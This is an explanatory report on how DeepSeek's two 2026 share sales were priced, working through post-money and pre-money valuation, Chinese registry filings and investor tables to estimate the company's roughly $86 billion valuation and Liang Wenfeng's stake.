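# DeepSeek's $86 Billion Valuation and Liang Wenfeng's Fortune

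## DeepSeek, its founder and how an unlisted company gets a price

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It develops large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, and releases them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, started it in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which funded it for about three years. DeepSeek first sold shares to outside investors in June 2026. It then made a larger sale, which was entered in the company registry in November. After that sale, news organisations valued the company at about $86 billion, although its shares are not traded on a stock exchange.

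### A laboratory inside a hedge fund

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning that computer models choose its trades. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan. Most of a fund's assets belong to its clients, but High-Flyer's trading profits were large enough to pay for computers that few Chinese companies could match. It built Firefly I, with 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models), for about 200 million yuan, then spent 1 billion yuan on Firefly II, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It had these chips before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China. In April 2023 the fund announced that it would pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at a human level. It named the new venture DeepSeek in May, and the venture became a separate company in July.

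Outside money was hard to get on Liang's terms. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and have to sell them within some years to repay their own backers. Liang told the journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that many of the funds he had talked to needed to sell in this way, wanted products on sale quickly and were wary of a company that put research first. A year later he had no short-term plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, adding that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. The second share sale of 2026 raised about a hundred times what Firefly II had cost, so some part of his reasoning about outside money had changed by then.

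DeepSeek became known worldwide for R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Released in January 2025, R1 performed about as well as American rivals at what DeepSeek reported to be a small fraction of their cost. Some people in the industry doubted the cost figures, but on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*) and the Nasdaq index fell 3%. Investors were pricing in DeepSeek's effect on other companies before any outsider had bought a stake in DeepSeek itself. Previews of its next major generation, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, followed in April 2026, and the software developer Simon Willison judged them to be almost at the frontier for far less money. The first outside investors bought stakes two months later.

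Liang (born 1985) comes from Zhanjiang, in the southern province of Guangdong, where his father taught in an elementary school. He entered Zhejiang University in Hangzhou at 17 and studied electronic engineering. He began trading with two classmates during the 2008 financial crisis and took a master's degree in 2010. After graduating, he moved to a cheap rented flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in one field after another, failing until he tried finance. According to Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, he opened an investment firm called Jacobi, after the German mathematician, in 2013, and co-founded High-Flyer two years later. He gives few interviews, and outsiders have to estimate what he owns. According to The Economist's *China’s mysterious new billionaires are conquering the world* (2026), he has never appeared live on Chinese television.

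### How a share sale sets a price

A listed company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares, but an unlisted company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so there is no latest price to use. In February 2025, when no outsider had yet bought into DeepSeek, seven startup founders and AI experts estimated its worth for Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Propels Founder Toward Ranks of World’s Richest* (2025). Their estimates ran from about $1 billion to more than $150 billion. Even within the middle of that range, $2 billion to $30 billion, Liang could have been either a minor billionaire or one of Asia's richest people in technology.

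A share sale puts one agreed price in place of the guesses. An invented company makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its founder owns all 100 shares. An investor pays the company 20 (in millions, say; the unit makes no difference) for 25 newly issued shares, which is 0.80 a share. There are now 125 shares, and the investor holds 25 of them, or 20%. At 0.80 each, all 125 come to 100. That is the post-money valuation, the value of the whole company at the round's price with the new cash already in its account. Nobody needs to count shares to find it, because it also follows from two facts about the deal:

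**post-money valuation = money raised ÷ fraction sold**

Here that is 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100. Subtracting the 20 in cash leaves 80, the pre-money valuation, which is the value the price implies for the company before the investment. It equals the founder's 100 old shares at 0.80 each.

The founder's stake has dropped from 100% to 80%. The founder has sold nothing, but the company has issued new shares to somebody else, which is called dilution. At the round's price, dilution costs the founder no money, since 80% of 100 is the same as 100% of 80. If the founder had sold 20 of the old shares instead, the percentage would have fallen just as far, but the payment would have gone to the founder and the company would have gained no cash.

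The investor paid only 20 of the 100 valuation. The other 80 comes from applying the price of the investor's 25 shares to 100 shares that nobody bought or sold. This assumes that all shares are alike, but in private deals they often differ. An investor may pay more for a share that carries a right to be repaid before the founder, and valuing the founder's ordinary shares at that price then overstates their worth.

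The invented company now sells shares a second time, for a total of 40. The table shows this sale at the old share price and at double that price.

| | First sale | Second sale, same share price | Second sale, doubled share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| New shares | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Price per share | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Pre-money valuation | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| Post-money valuation | 100 | 140 | 240 |
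| Founder's percentage | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Value of founder's shares | 80 | 80 | 160 |

If the share price is unchanged, the headline valuation still rises 40%, from 100 to 140, but the whole increase is the new cash. No investor has paid more per share than before, and the founder is no richer. If the share price doubles, the headline valuation rises from 100 to 240, with 40 of the increase coming from the new cash and 100 from the higher share price. Comparing the new pre-money valuation (200) with the old post-money valuation (100) shows the change in share price alone. Headlines usually compare one post-money valuation with the next, which includes the new cash and so overstates the rise in share price, especially when the round is large. DeepSeek's second round was about twice the size of its first.

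### What outsiders can see

Part of the formula is public in China's company registry, which lists each company's registered capital, a nominal sum that its owners commit to pay in. An owner's share of that sum normally sets the owner's percentage of the company. Suppose the invented company started with a registered capital of 10, or 0.10 for each of its 100 shares. The 25 new shares raise it to 12.5. Of the investor's 20, only 2.5 counts as registered capital, and the other 17.5 goes into a reserve in the company's accounts. Someone who looks up the entry can see that 2.5 of the 12.5 is new and that the investor therefore holds 20%, but not that the investor paid 20.

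Registered capital has grown by 25%, from 10 to 12.5, but the fraction sold is 20%. Dividing the 20 raised by 25% gives 80, which is the pre-money valuation, so a person who mistakes the growth for the fraction sold will report the pre-money valuation as the post-money valuation.

The amount invested has to come from another source, usually people close to the deal who speak to reporters anonymously. Dividing that amount by the fraction in the registry gives an implied valuation, which outsiders have calculated and the company has not announced. Small errors in either figure directly affect the result. If the investor's stake in the example were 19% instead of 20%, the same payment of 20 would imply a valuation of about 105; at 21%, it would be about 95.

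The published figures on DeepSeek come from three kinds of publisher. Commercial databases such as Tianyancha and Qichacha reproduce registry entries. Reporters supply the amounts raised and the valuations. Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, attributes the size and price of the June round to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and The Information. DeepSeek did not answer AFP's request for comment and has published no amount or valuation for either round. Wealth indexes use the company's valuation to estimate its founder's fortune. The best known is the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, a daily estimate of the net worth of the world's 500 richest people.

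These publishers' estimates can differ widely within days. In mid-July 2026 a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models* (2026), valued DeepSeek at $50 billion, the price of the June round, and put Liang's fortune at $36 billion. Less than a week later The Economist valued the company at $71 billion, based on a round then still under way, and Liang's fortune at roughly $38 billion. The company valuations differ by 42% but the fortunes by only about 6%, so the fortunes cannot both come from the same calculation.

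Errors also arise when one outlet repeats another. *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that cites The Straits Times, converts the 100 billion yuan of the second round into $19.37 billion, while other accounts give about $15 billion. The report probably mistook Singapore dollars for US dollars. The Straits Times is a Singapore paper and often adds amounts in Singapore dollars, and at the rate in its July story (US$36 billion to S$46.5 billion), US$15 billion is almost exactly S$19.37 billion. A reader who divided the wrong sum by the fraction sold would have overestimated the company's value by about $25 billion.

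By late November 2026, several figures for the second round were circulating. On 30 October, *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, a report on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, put the money raised at 105.5 billion yuan and the valuation at 615.5 billion yuan, citing foreign media and their unnamed sources. A valuation of 608 billion yuan also circulated. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion*, repeated Bloomberg's figures of about 100 billion yuan raised, an implied valuation of about $86 billion and a fortune of $55 billion for Liang. According to Kommersant, Liang's stake had fallen from 81.65% to 67.4%.

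## The first outside round and its price of about $50 billion

The seven people who valued DeepSeek for Bloomberg in February 2025 had no accounts or share sale to work from, so several of them compared it with other AI companies. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that ran the story, listed valuations ranging from $3 billion for Zhipu in China and $6 billion for Mistral in France to $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. Chanakya Ramdev, the founder of a Canadian telecoms company, took half of OpenAI's valuation and arrived at $150 billion. Rudina Seseri of the venture capital firm Glasswing Ventures also started from OpenAI and Anthropic, but her figure was "at least" $1 billion. OpenAI's value was itself in dispute that week, because investors led by Elon Musk had just bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled it. The 150-fold gap between Ramdev's and Seseri's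 figures supports the view of Jeffrey Emanuel, who ran a blockchain startup, that it was "basically impossible to give a convincing answer" about a secretive company funded by its founder's trading profits.

### From $10 billion to $50 billion in two months

The first asking price came fourteen months later, when the American technology news site The Information reported on 17 April 2026 that DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion or more. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026), which summarised that report, the money would pay for computing power and top researchers. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation*, gave the narrower purpose of setting a price for staff share options. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now, and DeepSeek's staff could hardly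 judge what theirs were worth when no outsider had ever bought a share. A small sale is enough to set a price, and $300 million at a $10 billion valuation is only 3% of the company.

The price and the amount then rose quickly. On 22 April The Information reported that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and Alibaba were in talks at a valuation of more than $20 billion. By 8 May, according to The Information, DeepSeek hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion), and Liang planned to be the largest investor. TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026), relaying a Reuters report in early June, gave a valuation of 350 to 400 billion yuan and said that fewer than ten investors would take part. When the round closed in mid-June, The Information put the valuation at more than $50 billion. Alibaba was not among the reported investors.

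The new cash accounts for little of the increase. If DeepSeek had been worth $10 billion and investors had added $7.4 billion at the same share price, the post-money valuation would have been about $17 billion. The remaining $30 billion or more came from a higher share price, which has several possible explanations.

One is the V4 model. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly launches first funding round at over $10 billion valuation* (2026) placed the first talks just before V4's launch, so the $10 billion figure predates the model. V4 was the largest open-weight model yet, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, and it runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which matters because DeepSeek cannot freely buy American ones. DeepSeek also made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, which left the model about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input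 text and 35 times cheaper for output text. Low prices bring in users, but they do not by themselves show that a company will earn much from them.

Investor demand is the other possible explanation for the price increase, and the evidence for it is somewhat better. In April, when DeepSeek was offering only $300 million in shares, Zhang's sources at state-owned investment institutions were already describing places in the round as very scarce. Offering more shares usually lowers the price, but DeepSeek's price rose even though it made its offer about 25 times larger, so the first offer must have been far below what investors were willing to buy. V4 may well have created some of that demand, and the order of events is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

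DeepSeek's own need for money also grew. On 26 June The Information reported that Mythos, a model from Anthropic, had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising. That would explain why the company wanted so much cash, but urgent need normally makes it harder to ask for a high price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng overtakes Amodei and Brockman as AI's richest founder* describes the round as lifting DeepSeek's valuation from about $10 billion to roughly $50 billion. The $10 billion was probably an opening figure for a small sale that never took place at that price. The June price is the first an outsider is known to have paid.

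### Who paid what

*DeepSeek首轮融资完成，传梁文锋砸200亿“一票独大”* (每日经济新闻, 2026), published in a Chinese financial daily on 16 June, listed nearly every payment, and these add up to 50 billion yuan. The national AI fund, a state investment fund, added about 0.98 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). That brings the total to the 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) that Chinese media usually give.

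Nearly all the outside investors bought in through Hangzhou Chengli, an investment vehicle that Liang manages. It gives them no votes in DeepSeek and locks up their money for five years. The company registry recorded the round in July, which made the vehicle's partners and their shares public, and 科创板日报's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026) published them. The table lists them beside the payments reported a month earlier.

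| Buyer | Reported payment, billion yuan | Share of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | not listed |
| Tencent | about 10 | over 33% |
| CATL (batteries) and an affiliate | about 5 | about 17% |
| NetEase (games) | about 3 | about 10% |
| JD.com (online retail) | about 3 | about 10% |
| IDG Capital | about 3 | about 10% |
| Monolith | about 3 | 9.7% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | about 1.5 | 5% |
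| Shixiang | about 1.5 | 5% |
| National AI fund | about 0.98 | none; it holds 0.28% of DeepSeek directly |

The two columns match closely. Without Liang and the state fund, the payments total 30 billion yuan, of which Tencent's 10 billion is a third, CATL's 5 billion a sixth and each 3 billion payment a tenth. This is useful confirmation because the June figures came from market talk that reporters had checked with their own sources. But it confirms only the proportions, since the percentages would be the same if every payment had been half as large.

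### The price in a luggage maker's filing

The missing amount came from an unlikely place. On 16 July Anhui Korrun, a listed Chinese maker of luggage, announced that a subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by Monolith. The fund had 2.9 billion yuan and spent all of it on a share of the vehicle, which gave it a look-through stake of 0.8265% in DeepSeek. Reuters did the division:

**2.9 billion yuan ÷ 0.8265% = 350.88 billion yuan ($51.82 billion)**

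The same filing also shows how much the vehicle raised. The fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 9.7% of it, which implies a total of about 29.9 billion yuan, almost exactly the sum of the reported payments. Listed companies are accountable for what they announce, so the filing is better evidence than an unnamed source. But it gives only a narrow view of DeepSeek. According to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026), Korrun left out DeepSeek's assets, revenue and profit, saying they were commercial secrets.

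Two other listed companies published stakes at about the same time, and their figures seemed to imply different valuations. By-Health, which sells food supplements, paid 130 million yuan for 0.04%, which implies a valuation of 325 billion yuan. Jiuan Medical paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies 357.1 billion. 上海证券报 asked in *DeepSeek估值到底多少？* (2026) how three companies could buy into the same round at valuations up to 32.1 billion yuan apart.

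Rounding is enough to explain the differences between the implied valuations. A stake published as 0.04% can be anything from 0.035% to 0.045%, so By-Health's payment fits any valuation between about 289 and 371 billion yuan. For Jiuan the range is about 349 to 366 billion. Korrun's stake is published to four significant digits, which leaves a range only about 0.04 billion wide. At a valuation of 350.88 billion, By-Health's stake would be 0.037% and Jiuan's 0.214%, which round to the published figures. The state fund's 0.98 billion yuan for 0.28% implies a valuation of 350 billion.

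Reuters called the figure a valuation implied by the transaction, not the definitive valuation of the round, because the filings do not specify whether the buyers received new or existing shares, or shares with special rights. The registry shows that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million to 16.4475 million yuan, an increase equal to 8.8% of the new total. *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) lists the new holders as the vehicle with 8.52% and the state fund with 0.28%, which also add up to 8.8%, so the outsiders' shares were new. The registry does not show whether those shares carry financial rights that Liang's lack.

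The 350.88 billion yuan valuation is post-money, because the published stakes are percentages of the company counting the new shares. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) also calls it post-money, as did the Financial Times, whose $52 billion figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek估值曝光* (2026). Most of the competing figures are approximations of the same number.

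| Reported valuation | What it probably is |
|---|---|
| About $50 billion | Post-money, rounded down from "more than $50 billion" |
| About 330 billion yuan | Post-money; the $50 billion converted into yuan and rounded down |
| $52 to $59 billion | Post-money; the range of 350 to 400 billion yuan from before the closing |
| About 400 billion yuan | The top of that range |
| About $45 billion | Pre-money, or a target from the negotiations |

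EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* gives the figure of "above 330 billion" yuan beside The Information's "more than" $50 billion. At the exchange rate in Reuters' July story, 6.77 yuan to the dollar, $50 billion is 339 billion yuan, so the yuan figure looks like a conversion rather than separate information. 第一财经's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026) still gave the post-money valuation as about 330 billion yuan in November, four months after the filings. The dollar range comes from China Money Network. TechNode converted the same 350 to 400 billion yuan to $49 to $56 billion, at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, but used a rate of about 6.8 for CATL's payment in the same article. 叶 rejected the 400 billion figure as market rumour once the filings were out.

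The Next Web reported that valuations from $45 billion to $59 billion had circulated, and that some were pre-money, some post-money and some targets, but it did not say which were which. Subtracting the full 51 billion yuan from 350.88 billion leaves a pre-money valuation of about 300 billion yuan, or $44 billion, which suggests that the $45 billion figure was pre-money.

The rest of this report uses a post-money valuation of 351 billion yuan as its baseline, or about $52 billion at 6.77 yuan to the dollar. Many headlines rounded this to $50 billion, as did Bloomberg when it put Liang's fortune at $36 billion in July.

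### A founder who buys into his own company

Liang was both an existing owner and a buyer in this round, supplying about 39% of the money. Outsiders can therefore learn less from the price than they could in an ordinary round, where buyers who want a low price have to agree with owners who want a high one.

Liang stood to gain from a high price even though he was buying shares himself, because he already owned nearly all of the company. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a founder owns all of a company and puts in 20 billion yuan while outsiders put in 31 billion. If both sides agree that the company was worth 300 billion beforehand, it is worth 351 billion afterwards and the outsiders hold 8.8%. If they agree on 600 billion, it is worth 651 billion and the outsiders hold 4.8%. At the higher price the founder's 20 billion buys fewer shares, but he ends up with 95.2% of the company instead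 of 91.2%. Liang's willingness to pay 20 billion yuan is therefore good evidence that he wanted the company to have the money, but it is almost no help in judging what a share was worth.

Leading the round helped Liang keep control of DeepSeek, a connection Jiang (2026) drew in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. If outsiders had supplied the whole 51 billion at the same valuation, they would hold 14.5% of the company instead of 8.8%.

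It is less clear what Liang received for the money. He is not among the vehicle's listed partners, whose shares already add up to about 100%. He also got no new shares in July. His direct stake fell from 34% to 31.01%, and the stake of Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership that holds most of the rest, fell from 66% to 60.19%. Both drops match the dilution that the outsiders' new shares would cause.

Liang had received new shares in April, while the talks were under way. Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* that DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 to 15 million yuan and that Liang funded the entire increase, raising his direct stake from 1% to 34%. If the 20 billion yuan paid for those shares, he paid 4,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, while the outsiders later paid about 21,300. The public record doesn't show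 whether it did, and he may instead have paid the money into the company's reserves without taking any new shares.

Dividing the headline 51 billion yuan raised by the July increase of 8.8% gives a valuation of 580 billion yuan, about 65% too high, because the 51 billion includes Liang's 20 billion but the 8.8% includes none of his shares. Dividing the outsiders' 31 billion by their 8.8% gives about 352 billion, in line with Korrun's filing.

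Liang's investment therefore did not set the price, but his cash still counts in the valuation, because the outsiders were buying part of a company that had, or was about to have, another 20 billion yuan in its account. That is a little under 6% of the 351 billion yuan valuation. It distorts the figure slightly, because most of it is money that Liang moved from his own account to a company he mostly owned.

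A more serious doubt is that some of the outside investors had reasons to buy besides the return on the shares, and such buyers may pay more than the shares alone would justify. CATL was trying to sell more power equipment to AI data centres when it decided to invest, according to The Information. Closer ties with DeepSeek could help Tencent compete with other Chinese technology companies, and the state fund serves national policy. Monolith, IDG Capital, Loyal Valley and Shixiang are investment firms with less obvious side benefits, and they put in about 9 billion yuan. The filings traced to Monolith's and Shixiang's funds are consistent with the price the state fund paid, so there is no sign that the strategic buyers paid extra.

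Other features of the deal suggest that the price may have understated DeepSeek's value. Investors normally pay less for shares that carry no votes and cannot be sold for five years. Demand still reportedly exceeded the number of shares on offer, so DeepSeek could perhaps have charged more. However, that demand was for only 8.8% of the company, and nobody had tried to sell the other 91.2% at the same price.

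## How the second round grew from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan

DeepSeek was selling shares again within about a month of the June closing. Several investors told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that the second round had opened by mid-July at the latest, as 邹 reported in *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* (2026). The round then doubled in size, as news organisations were already reporting in October. The company registry entry followed in November and lists the buyers but not what they paid.

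### A false start in July

Most later accounts give 50 billion yuan as the original target. Bloomberg first reported a smaller figure of at least 10 billion yuan, at a pre-money valuation of 480 billion, according to DoNews's *消息梁文锋对闭门谈话纪要外泄不满* (2026). At 6.77 yuan to the dollar, that valuation is $71 billion, which is the figure The Economist used in July. "At least 10 billion" does not rule out 50 billion, but the target may already have grown once before Caijing printed the higher number in August.

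Bloomberg's story mainly reported that DeepSeek had told some investors verbally in late July that it was postponing the signing. Bloomberg's sources said one reason was that Liang was unhappy about online posts claiming to repeat his private remarks to first-round investors about Nvidia's chips and about Chinese and American AI. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) says that Bloomberg had not confirmed the posts were genuine and that negotiations continued during the pause.

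On 5 August 邹 reported, citing several people involved in the deal, that DeepSeek had restarted the round after a short pause. It wanted to raise 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion and planned to sign in late August. Both sides hoped to keep the deal quiet this time, and some firms that had been trying to invest had not heard that the round had reopened. DeepSeek did not answer Caijing's questions.

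第一财经 found that the round's investment vehicle, Hangzhou Chengyan (杭州程砚), also dates from August. Its Chinese name differs by one character from that of Hangzhou Chengli, the first round's vehicle.

### From 50 billion to 105.5 billion

The round was still open a month after the planned signing, and reporters were still giving its original size. The Information's 24 September headline, *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, put the round at about 50 billion yuan.

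Twelve days later, on 6 October, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion). Term sheets signed by investors suggested the total could approach 100 billion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). A term sheet sets out the price and main conditions of an investment before the final contract. It usually does not oblige anyone to pay, but it is firmer evidence than verbal interest. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) attributes the extra demand to the release of DeepSeek's latest model.

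On 22 October Bloomberg reported that the round totalled 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). Reuters reported about the same amount that day, citing two people familiar with the matter. They expected the round to close within days but said the terms could still change (both reports are in China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026), Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's story, so it probably relayed it before finding its own sources. DeepSeek's news page carried no announcement. The round had closed by 24 October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Financing Reaches 100 Billion Yuan After Fundraising Goal Rises* (2026).

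The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave the more exact figure of 105.5 billion yuan on 30 October, based on "details of the round" that the site had obtained. A Chinese summary, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), counts nearly 30 investors and gives amounts or ranges for many of them. The other reported totals are probably roundings of this figure. For example, 凤凰网科技's *腾讯、宁德时代都来了* (2026) gave a range of 100 to 106 billion in November, and 105.5 rounds up to 106.

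Accounts of the increases differ slightly. China Daily, citing Bloomberg, reports that the target rose at least twice, from 50 billion to 80 billion yuan and then to about 100 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that it rose from 50 billion to about 100 billion and finally to 105.5 billion. The 80 billion may never have been a target, since Bloomberg's 6 October report gave it as the minimum DeepSeek was about to secure.

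Money from outside investors grew more than the two rounds' totals suggest. Liang supplied about 20 billion of the first round's 51 billion yuan, but he is not among the reported buyers in the second. Outsiders therefore put in about 31 billion yuan in the first round and 105.5 billion in the second, more than three times as much.

### The registry entry in November

On 19 November, 第一财经 and 每日经济新闻 reported that DeepSeek's registered capital had risen by about 21.1%, from 16.4475 million to 19.918707 million yuan, and that Hangzhou Chengyan was a new shareholder. 第一财经 took the registry data from the database Qichacha, and 每日经济新闻 took it from Tianyancha. Hangzhou Chengyan had also gained 31 partners and now has 32, including its general partner, a company that Liang controls.

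In the entry, the vehicle's registered contributions rose from 6,000 yuan to 3.439 billion yuan, about a thirtieth of what investors reportedly paid. The larger figure is probably a bookkeeping unit rather than the amount invested. According to Yicai Global, the vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which corresponds to about 3.44 million yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. The partners seem to have entered 1,000 yuan in contributions for each yuan of that capital.

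If the ratio is exactly 1,000, the vehicle took 3.438979 million of the 3.471207 million yuan in new capital. That leaves 32,228 yuan, or 0.93%, for another buyer. The national AI fund is the obvious candidate, because it holds its first-round shares directly and reportedly invested again. A 0.93% share of 105.5 billion yuan is 0.98 billion, which is what the fund paid in June. 智东西 reports that the fund's second payment was 1 billion yuan, the same as its first.

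### More shares at the same price

When investors want more shares than a company has offered, the company can raise the price or issue more shares. DeepSeek appears to have kept its August asking price and issued more shares.

A pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, divided by 16.4475 million yuan of registered capital, gives a price of about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of capital. That is about 43% more than the roughly 21,300 yuan outsiders paid in June. At 30,400 yuan, an investment of 105.5 billion yuan buys 3.470 million yuan of new capital, close to the increase of 3.471 million yuan shown in the registry.

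The table applies the same price to each reported size of the round.

| Reported size, billion yuan | Date of report | Growth in registered capital | Fraction of DeepSeek sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 August | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 6 October | 16.0% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 22 October | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| 105.5 | 30 October | 21.1% | 17.4% |
| Registry entry, no amount given | 19 November | 21.1% | 17.4% |

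If DeepSeek had sold only the original 9.1% for 105.5 billion yuan, investors would have paid about 64,100 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, and the registered capital would have grown by only 10%. It instead issued more shares, which diluted the existing owners further. A holder with 10% of DeepSeek before the round would have kept 9.1% if the round had stopped at 50 billion yuan, but has 8.3% after the larger sale.

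The registry also fits a slightly lower price. At the 480 billion yuan that Bloomberg reported in July, the same new capital would have brought in about 101 billion yuan, which a reporter could fairly call "about 100 billion". The reported payments count against that. 智东西, following The Information, gives 10 billion yuan for Tencent and 7.5 billion for Monolith. Dividing each payment by the buyer's share of the vehicle produces the same total:

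**10 billion yuan ÷ 9.5653% = 104.5 billion yuan**

**7.5 billion yuan ÷ 7.1740% = 104.5 billion yuan**

Adding about 1 billion from the national AI fund gives 105.5 billion. As in the first round, matching proportions do not prove the amounts. But investors tend to commit round sums, and with a total of 104.5 billion before the fund's money, nearly every buyer's share is a whole or half number of billions. If everyone had paid 4% less, Tencent would have paid 9.6 billion and Monolith 7.2 billion. The 105.5 billion figure is therefore probably right, and the price was probably 500 billion pre-money.

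It is harder to say why DeepSeek did not charge more. In spring it had increased both the amount it was raising and the price. By October many investors had signed term sheets, so a higher price would have meant either reopening those agreements or charging later investors more than early signers for the same shares. DeepSeek may also have cared more about getting the cash quickly than about giving up a few percentage points of ownership.

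### What the money is for

DeepSeek has not publicly explained the size of the round, so the reasons also come from unnamed people. They most often cite the need for computing power. The money was to pay for more capacity, according to China Money Network's July summary. In September TechNode reported plans for a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, and in October Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was putting more into AI data centres and open-source models.

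The Information's sources gave two reasons for the doubling. One is the price of American chips, which export controls have made scarce in China. 智东西 relays that the price there of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of the round, to more than five times what a similar server costs in most countries. Even if DeepSeek had planned to spend all of the original 50 billion yuan on these servers, the same number would now cost about 63 billion, so the price rise would explain only about 13 billion of the extra 55 billion.

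DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. Shares in two listed Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, had fallen sharply, partly because early investors sold when their lock-up periods ended. A company that expects prices to fall has good reason to sell more shares at the current price, so this motive fits DeepSeek's decision to enlarge the round better than the cost of servers does.

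The round also needed willing investors to grow, and many were left over from June. One investor involved in the deal told Caijing that the first round had drawn more than 100 billion yuan of interest for the 50 billion that DeepSeek raised. That figure may overstate demand, because expressions of interest are easy to make and investors who expect to receive only part of what they request often ask for more than they want. Still, 邹 found that firms on the first round's waiting list were negotiating again in the second, alongside existing investors who wanted to add to their stakes.

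### Who bought

The registry lists each partner's share of the vehicle. The table shows the shares 第一财经 published and the payment each implies if the vehicle raised 104.5 billion yuan. The newspaper attributes Tencent's and CATL's amounts to market talk.

| Buyer | Business | Share of the vehicle | Implied payment, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Internet | 9.5653% | 10 |
| CATL, through three funds | Batteries | 9.5653% together | 10 |
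| China Mobile's investment arm | Telecoms | 7.6522% | 8 |
| CITIC Securities Investment | Finance | 7.6522% | 8 |
| Monolith | Investment firm | 7.1740% | 7.5 |
| CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley, Boyu, Shixiang | Investment firms | about 3.35% each | 3.5 each |
| IDG Capital | Investment firm | about 3.32% | 3.5 |
| Shixi Capital, linked to the chip company GigaDevice | Investment firm | over 3.3% | about 3.5 |
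| Gaorong, Legend Capital | Investment firms | about 2.87% each | 3 each |
| China Telecom | Telecoms | about 2.87% | 3 |
| Meituan | Internet (food delivery) | about 2.87% | 3 |
| vivo | Phones | about 2.87% | 3 |
| Midea | Home appliances | about 2.87% | 3 |
| Luxshare | Electronics manufacturing | about 2.77% | 2.9 |
| NetEase | Internet (games) | about 2.39% | 2.5 |
| GigaDevice | Chips | about 1.43% | 1.5 |
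| Ctrip | Internet (travel) | about 1.43% | 1.5 |
| Xiaohongshu (Rednote) | Internet (social media) | about 0.96% | 1 |
| Geely | Cars | about 0.96% | 1 |

These buyers hold about 89% of the vehicle. The Information also names the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, the chip manufacturer SMIC, the insurer China Life and the investment bank CICC, but 第一财经's list includes none of them. They may hold part of the remaining 11%, or may have invested through a fund under another name. The count of investors roughly matches the registry. Counting CATL's three funds as one investor, the 31 new partners represent at most 29 investors in the vehicle, and the national AI fund brings the total to at most 30.

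Tencent's second-round purchase gives it an indirect stake of about 1.65% in DeepSeek (9.5653% of 17.3%), in addition to what it kept from the first round.

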